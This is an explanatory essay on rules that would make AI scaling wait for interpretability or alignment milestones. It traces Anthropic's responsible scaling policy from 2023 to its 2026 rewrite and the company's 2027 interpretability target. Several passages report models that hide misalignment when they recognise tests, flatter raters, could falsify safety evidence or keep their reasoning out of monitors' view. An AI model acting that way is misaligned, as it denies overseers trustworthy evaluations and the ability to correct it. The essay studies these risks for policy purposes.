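# Making AI scaling wait for interpretability or alignment milestones

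## What it means to make scaling wait for a safety milestone

Companies that build AI improve their systems mostly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, more data or better methods than the last. Since 2023, some researchers, developers and legislators have proposed that scaling stop at some point and resume only when there is specific evidence of safety. The proposals differ widely in the evidence they would require. Some would require safeguards that engineers already know roughly how to build, such as protection against theft of the model. Others would require a scientific result that nobody has yet obtained, such as a reliable way to determine a model's goals from its internal workings. Nobody knows how long a stop that depends on a scientific result would last, so it is hard to estimate in advance what would be lost by stopping.

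### Scaling, interpretability and alignment

A modern general-purpose model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers feed the network vast amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

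In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that stops only pretraining therefore leaves developers two productive ways to make models more capable.

No one writes a model's numbers by hand or can simply read from them why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. This is difficult because a model spreads each piece of information across many units, and the available methods rely on large simplifications. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

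Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and the term also refers to research on improving it. Misalignment can arise because training rewards something measurable that only partly matches the developers' real aim. For instance, a model rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to flatter them.

Interpretability and alignment meet over a practical problem, that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour. Interpretability researchers at the company then located the internal signal that accompanied the model's recognition of a test and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The risk that tests of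 outward behaviour will miss such problems is the main reason people who want scaling to wait so often want it to wait for interpretability.

### The five parts of a conditional stop

A conditional stop is a rule that forbids a step, such as training a stronger model, until a stated condition holds. It has five parts: the forbidden step; the trigger, which starts the stop; the release condition, which must hold before work resumes; the judge, who decides whether that condition holds; and the escape clause, which lifts the stop early in certain cases, such as when a rival has caught up. Many proposals don't specify one or two of these parts.

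Developers have already written similar rules, called if-then commitments, in which they promise to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability. For example, a company might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) gathers such promises into one document. Anthropic published the first RSP in 2023, and twelve companies published or updated comparable frameworks in 2025.

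These frameworks differ most in which activities they would stop. Among the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's and Meta's would both halt further development at their highest risk levels, in OpenAI's case until safeguards reached a matching standard. Amazon's would withhold only public release. Nvidia's highest level called for a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. A company can therefore make a detailed if-then commitment that never requires it to stop scaling.

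The trigger is usually a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, though a rule could also use an amount of computing power or take effect immediately. Test results are seldom conclusive. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so in practice the trigger was a lack of reassuring evidence.

The conditions for further scaling range from a checklist of installed protections to a milestone, which is a research result such as the ability to detect most flaws in a model. So far, the developer itself has usually judged whether the conditions are met. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before a model's release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They also found only limited outside assessment of whether developers follow their own frameworks. An escape clause makes it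 easier for a developer in a competitive industry to promise to wait, but the promise may then lapse when competition is most intense.

### Two rules side by side

Two invented rules show how much depends on the trigger and the release condition. The other three parts are the same in both.

| Part | Safeguard rule | Understanding rule |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training any more capable model | Training any more capable model |
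| Trigger | Tests show that the current model could help a novice make a biological weapon | None; the stop applies from the outset |
| Release condition | Listed protections against theft and misuse are in place and withstand a specified attack | Scientists show that they understand the current model well enough to rule out dangerous goals |
| Judge | An outside auditor | An outside auditor |
| Escape clause | None | None |

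Under the safeguard rule, a developer can anticipate a pause. It can track its models' test scores, hire security engineers a year early and have the protections ready before they are required, so that training never pauses. If the protections are late, the developer can still break the remaining work into tasks and estimate how long each will take, though the estimates may be poor because strong security can take years to build.

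We have no similar basis for forecasting when the understanding rule would end. That would require dividing the distance left to the goal by the speed of progress, and we have no figure for either.

It is unclear how far away the milestone is because researchers have no agreed measure of "understood". Much interpretability work in 2023 and 2024 relied on sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits a model's internal activity into components that people can label. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic acknowledged that they had no gold-standard way to assess how good the results were. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the same technique and improved its usual score, which measures how closely the components reproduce the original activity. Looking back, Nanda and colleagues could not say what score would have been good enough, or what a given score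 implied about usefulness. An auditor under the understanding rule would have to answer the same question before a company could go ahead with its training programme.

Well-placed researchers disagree about how fast interpretability is progressing. In 2025 DeepMind's team gave up the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim and turned to narrower safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Weeks before that update, however, the start-up Goodfire had argued that the individual units of a network, its neurons, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire could switch off the great majority of weak neuron activations in a model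 and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs. The shifts at DeepMind and Anthropic are evidence that full understanding is not close, but they do not measure the rate of progress.

Research can also finish early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would at least match the combined findings of the outsiders it pays through its bug bounty. It said it was moderately confident but warned that progress might be hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, 2026. Success on that goal could be judged by comparing two sets of findings. The understanding rule has no such test, so even a success might go unrecognised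 or be disputed for years.

The unknown length of the wait matters because the losses grow over time. A developer that waits alone loses some of its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. It forgoes revenue from the model it did not train. It also keeps paying for computing power, which it must either leave idle or move to other work, such as safety research or serving existing customers. If it moves the computing power, it loses only the difference in value between the two uses. Any benefit the later model would have brought to medicine or science also reaches people later. These losses can't simply be added together, because revenue that one company loses to a competitor is not a loss to society as a whole, and users hardly wait at all if the competitor soon offers an equally good model.

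### The 2023 dispute over the default

Versions of both rules had advocates in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter prompted a long argument, much of it on internet forums used by AI safety researchers, about whether scaling should continue until a danger appears or stop until someone shows that it is safe.

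One essay, written for a forum debate that September, favoured letting developers continue scaling until their systems reached a set capability threshold. It suggested that a developer might have to stop once its systems could complete 80% of the subtasks involved in copying themselves without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer could restart after showing that the associated risks would not arise. According to the essay, stopping later would give safety researchers stronger models to study. It would also attract wider support, because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The essay acknowledged that an immediate, unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game.

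In October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), took the argument further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent halt must have some condition for resuming in mind, and should therefore campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He distinguished two kinds of test. Capability evaluations, which he thought careful engineers could make reliable, test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. Nobody yet knew how to make reliable safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He therefore wanted policies to begin with capability tests and openly acknowledge that the safety test for the most dangerous models was still missing. Governments would later turn the policies into law. Once models could seize control from people, developers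 would either pass a test based on real understanding of the model or remain blocked until interpretability was solved.

Hubinger's plan therefore ends with a rule much like the understanding rule. He wanted it to apply later, and he thought companies would more readily agree to give up future gains than present ones.

In a comment posted the same day, a user named aaguirre objected that the plan presumed the risk would eventually be shown to be gone. The commenter argued that a stop should last until that happens, and that it may be impossible. If a company can restart once it believes its own models are safe, the competitive pressure that drives scaling will also discourage it from pausing and push it to restart quickly. Aaguirre therefore wanted developers to have to convince outside organisations before proceeding. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, wanted companies to stop building bigger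 systems and leave the terms of any restart for later.

David Krueger objected to the plan's trigger. He wrote that new ways to get more ability out of an existing model appear often and unpredictably, and that a model embedded in a larger system can do things that no test of the model alone would reveal. Hubinger conceded that his claim about reliability had probably been too strong, but replied that such gains were generally small compared with those from scaling. Later developments support Krueger's objection. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of progress to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, and report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Both trends make it more likely that a dangerous capability goes unnoticed and the stop begins too late.

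Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of the case for stopping at once but still backed responsible scaling policies. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and therefore had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the existing path. If the decision had been his alone, the world would have paused immediately. The pause would have covered general improvements in capability, the most useful hardware for large training runs and relevant advances in algorithms. It would have ended when people knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumed before they exceeded that limit. He could not say how long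 the necessary alignment breakthroughs would take, and thought that a single pause, or a series of pauses separated by small steps forward, might plausibly last for decades.

Karnofsky held back because only part of this might be achieved. If a ban on large training runs let hardware and algorithms keep improving, progress after the ban ended could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and a ban in only some countries could send researchers to others. He saw responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with quite different estimates of the risk could accept, provided that nobody mistook them for a substitute for regulation. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress, with broad public support and the implicit aim of lasting until scientists could bound the risks, would probably be good even without international enforcement. He thought a pause by executive order,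 with patchy enforcement and a likely reversal at the next change of government, would be bad, though he wasn't very confident in either view.

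## Anthropic's commitment to pause and its replacement in 2026

Much of the 2023 dispute concerned Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published that September, in which the company promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic loosened parts of the promise in 2024 and 2025 and withdrew most of it in February 2026. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

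### Levels, safeguards and the promise to pause

The first version of the policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level described what a model could do and the safeguards the company had to have in place.

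ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable, or not enough of an improvement on a search engine, to help an attacker much. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic then had to protect the model with much stronger security against theft, and could not release it if world-class red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this condition with a promise only to perform red-teaming.

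The company meant the rule to take effect before a model became dangerous. It promised to repeat its tests at least every three months and to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed could grow about sixfold in "effective compute" before reaching the next threshold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as added computing power. If a test showed warning signs, the company had to have the next level's safeguards ready before scaling further.

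Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for ASL-4, but it promised to do so before any of its models reached ASL-3. It said in the announcement that these safeguards might depend on solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate from a model's internal mechanisms that it was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. If Anthropic had made such a demonstration a requirement in the policy, ASL-4 would have included an interpretability milestone.

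Anthropic described the duty to pause differently to different audiences. Its announcement said that the system of levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if scaling outstripped its ability to comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said that perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling, delay the release of new models, or both. The language was still firm in 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

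The original 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. One example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, contained a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its requirements in that situation would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception already contained the argument behind the 2026 rewrite.

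*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a piece on the forum LessWrong, credits the policy with making such commitments more common across the industry. But its writer thought Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly, at least to people working on AI safety, because it did not strictly require a pause and the writer doubted that the company would pause until its safeguards were sufficient. The criticism seems fair to the policy's text, but anyone who had read only the company's statement to the British government had good reason to think the pause was binding.

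### The third level arrives without a pause

Anthropic made its first large revision to the policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model's ability to replicate and adapt without human help had previously triggered stricter safeguards automatically. After the revision, this ability triggered only further tests and faster preparation, because the company had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

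Several other changes gave the company more discretion. It replaced detailed lists of safeguards with a general standard that safeguards had to meet. It doubled the longest interval between full assessments to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. In one stricter change, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests it had chosen in advance.

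At the same time, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It changed the rules on the interval and the buffer to fit what it had been able to do.

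In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. This affected the fourth level, which it had not written. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The company activated ASL-3 two months later, in May 2025, without stopping training. It had published its plans for the safeguards seven months earlier, when many of the security measures were already in place. It had also built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) judged that the standard was feasible at a reasonable cost to the company, and that the policy had led its staff to develop the classifiers faster. This is the best evidence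 that a conditional commitment to pause can speed up safety work without an actual pause, though engineers already knew roughly how to build these protections.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it took effect. The standard had already excluded protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That may well be right, but a company that can revise its release condition as the deadline arrives is less likely to have to delay a release.

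The trigger was also vaguer than the 2023 text had suggested. By 2026 the company's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. In this "zone of ambiguity", the company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

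Anthropic then had the same difficulty ruling out a threshold whose requirements would have been harder to meet. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, although the policy did not yet require one. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

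Anthropic never publicly invoked the pause under the first two versions. Its February rewrite discussed the case of a developer that pauses for safety while others continue, and said this had not yet happened.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 ended that promise on the grounds that if a careful developer pauses and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how a lone pause would affect rivals.

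In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons from experience. In 2023 it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, such as becoming able to help make a biological weapon, it could apply safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were unclear. Anthropic could still act despite the uncertainty, but it could persuade few others to do so. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway in the US federal government.

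The higher levels also looked impossible for Anthropic to meet alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of AI models from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when a target is their top priority. RAND had concluded that this was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It preferred to say openly that it could not keep a promise to meet the higher levels alone.

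Anthropic thought parts of its original plan had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. In his 2023 defence of these policies, Hubinger had expected laws to follow the voluntary commitments and make them binding. The laws Anthropic cited require companies to write and disclose plans, but not to pause. Since nothing bound its rivals to pause, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to do so.

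### What the company still promises to do alone

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It ties both to four capabilities. The table is based on the July 2026 text.

| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
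| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Could carry out damaging sabotage from a position of trust | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, and the company's monitoring, in regular reports | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
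| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Complete security projects, monitor internal development, audit alignment and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that no state, no insider and no dangerous goal in the model itself will lead to catastrophe |

In the lower rows, Anthropic plans to carry out certain activities but recommends that the industry demonstrate a result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, uses similar terms to describe the commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic will at least maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. At the sabotage threshold, it will give details of its models' capabilities and its monitoring. When a model can automate research, it will pursue the relevant goals on a published list.

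The recommendation for automated research comes closest to a milestone. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its models did not acquire dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic expects such an argument to combine limits on the models' access, monitoring of their behavior, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive. It also warns that by then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence and may be able to falsify it, so the standard of proof should be very high. The argument does not have to rest on interpretability, since strict enough monitoring and restrictions might support part of it. Anthropic does not promise to stop if it cannot make the argument, except in the situations it set out in an appendix.

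### Waiting only while ahead

Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has made that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

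This last condition limits the wait. Suppose that Anthropic is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and would no longer call a lead of two months significant. If it stands still and the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month, and the promise lapses after six. The company would wait for a safety argument that takes four months to produce, but if the argument takes three years, the company may carry on without it after six months. The longest possible wait now depends on the rival's progress, which the company can at least try to estimate, rather than on how long the science takes. The promise therefore gives no protection against a safety problem that takes longer to solve than the lead lasts.

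Anthropic made a separate promise for the case where its competitors are careful. It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it has done so, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

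None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong safeguards, although this situation most worried the company when it rewrote the policy. The burden of proof has also changed. In 2025, uncertainty about a model was enough for Anthropic to apply ASL-3. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement. Rivals have little reason to share that information, since the strength of an unreleased model is a trade secret.

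The company has also revised the meaning of "highly capable" twice. In February 2026, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either progress itself or researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant progress. The difference matters because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

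The July version offers two ways to cross the line. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for progress to run at double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, where automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold. Together they give a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year delivers two such gains, one on top of the other:

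(3 × 3)² = 81.

Under Appendix A, heavy automation of research does not by itself start the obligation to wait. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, the overall rate of progress would stay level, and Anthropic would not consider this part of the test met. Anthropic argues that such a trend could well continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It concedes that this has been difficult to define.

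In April, after readers asked whether it would now pause only in the cases listed in the appendix, the company also added a sentence saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or release in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as clarifying a freedom it had always had, though any company is free to pause. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI could not be built. He also wanted the industry to slow down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay accompanied a decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks.

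### How Risk Reports replace the gate

Under the old policy, Anthropic asked whether its safeguards met the standard for a given level. Since February 2026 it has asked whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and it publishes its answer in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models that the company judges to add significantly to the danger, which include at least those that do large-scale research fully autonomously. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising it.

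For each threat, the staff describe what the models can do, how the company has tried to reduce the danger and how much risk remains. They must state whether a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations for the industry. Readers can therefore learn if the company is falling short of those recommendations while it continues to scale. Anthropic hopes that publicity about such gaps will move governments to act.

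The company may also argue that its models add little to risks its competitors create anyway. It calls this marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the decision. They review the report and colleagues' criticism of it, approve the report, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

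Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that an independent researcher could not assess the conclusions. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company should not choose organisations that depend on its goodwill to survive. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers see an almost complete text and can disagree in public, but they cannot delay training.

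The August 2026 report shows the kind of argument that Anthropic now uses in place of a fourth level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models using eight claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears in all circumstances and that the company has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

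Four moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons, but a much weaker one if a single fault could spoil several of them. One such fault, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That could distort both the current results and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic includes the claims about monitoring and about the models' limited ability to act in secret partly to cover this possibility.

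### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, is the part of the new policy that most resembles a set of milestones. Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself on them and can change them. It describes them as ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It has promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. Missing a goal does not stop training, but Anthropic must report the miss in its next Risk Report.

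Anthropic hopes the public list will get people in different departments to put a shared safety project ahead of commercial work, as the threat of a pause once did. The record after eight months is mixed. Anthropic did best on the red-teaming goal, which it reached almost three months early. It compared its automated system with outside bounty hunters on 8 questions about biological weapons and 3 generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months.

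Two long-range security projects went less smoothly, and nobody outside Anthropic assessed the results of either. One was to find out what it would take to develop AI on networks with no outside connection. In May the company moved the target date from May 15 to September 30 so that the same staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. By then its staff doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which was when they thought powerful AI might arrive. In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes to measure how much productivity would suffer, but had given less attention to the matching physical security.

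Timing is another difficulty. Anthropic thinks its systems might fully automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, as early as the start of 2027. Its goals for investigating attacks automatically and for keeping central records of all critical AI development are due on January 1, 2027, but the large programme of ordinary security improvements is not due until July 1. Under the 2023 policy, a gap like this between capabilities and safeguards would have been a reason to hold back the model, but the roadmap has no such rule.

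Of the goals in the original roadmap, the alignment goal fared worst. It was to uphold Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company planned systematic alignment assessments that would make real use of interpretability, and it planned to test them by having people try to fool them. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked representative training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching.

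Anthropic then retired the goal while it considered which goals would help alignment most. It kept a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new version. The October list had goals with target dates for security, policy and safeguards against misuse, but none for alignment. Anthropic had partly followed up the 2023 remark about interpretability, in that its researchers now look inside each new model for signs of misalignment and publish some of what they find. It had not said what they would have to find, or fail to find, before the company could train the next model.

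## Whether research can supply the milestone: Anthropic's 2027 interpretability target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A rule that made scaling wait for interpretability could use that target as the condition for letting scaling proceed, provided that someone could tell when it had been met.

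Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and for its general strengths and gaps. Then they would adjust the training and scan the model again. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing models at the fourth level of Anthropic's safety policy, a level the company never fully defined.

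Amodei expected the finished scanner to take longer than the 2027 target. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his own estimates, powerful AI might arrive years before it can be reliably inspected. He proposed that the US and other democracies secure a lead of one or two years over China by restricting chip exports, and spend part of that lead on interpretability before going further. This resembles a conditional stop, though he didn't specify what would trigger it or who would judge whether the condition had been met. He opposed requiring scans by law for now, because it wasn't clear what such a law should ask companies to do.

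### What became of the target

Much of Amodei's optimism came from recent results at Anthropic. Its researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Features are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers had also begun to trace circuits, the steps by which features lead to an answer. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature, which combines with the "capital" feature to produce Austin. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that only 100 to 200 people work on this kind of analysis full time.

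Google DeepMind's team had reached a more cautious conclusion by the end of 2025. Nanda and colleagues gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim and proposed measuring progress on "proxy tasks", practical problems in current models whose solutions researchers can check. They thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that matters most today, namely large models carrying out long tasks in complicated settings. Proxy tasks make progress easier to measure, but solving a series of them does not show that a tool can detect most of a model's problems.

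Anthropic's roadmap of February 2026 set a lower bar. By October 1, the company planned to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that added something to behavioural tests. A single discovery that those tests had missed would arguably have been enough. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. If a rule required a scan before each further step, every model would have to wait for that work. The company retired the roadmap goal in October.

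On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a change of priorities that moved Anthropic further from its original plan. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It was making better progress at translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and Anthropic had begun to build monitors from tools that do this and run them on its working systems. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

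Lindsey also explained why the need had become more urgent. Many safety checks rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

"By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year, so in early December 2026 the deadline was between a few weeks and about a year away. On a plain reading, Anthropic had not met the target, since a tool that reliably detected most problems would surely qualify as a primary line of defence. Anthropic has not published a measure that would let an outsider settle the question.

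In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on reducing risk could keep up. He thought an extra year or two, about as much time as he had hoped to gain from export controls, could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little sense in the slowdown others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. He argued that today's models were worth studying for that purpose.

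### Detecting most flaws

Amodei's target is one of at least four results that a rule could require before scaling continues. Three others are explaining a stated share of a model's computation, predicting a model's behaviour before training it, and finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

To measure whether a tool detects most of a model's flaws, researchers would need to know how many flaws the model has, and nobody knows this for a real model. They could wait for users to find problems and then check how many the tool had already caught, but this would take months for each model and count only the flaws that users found.

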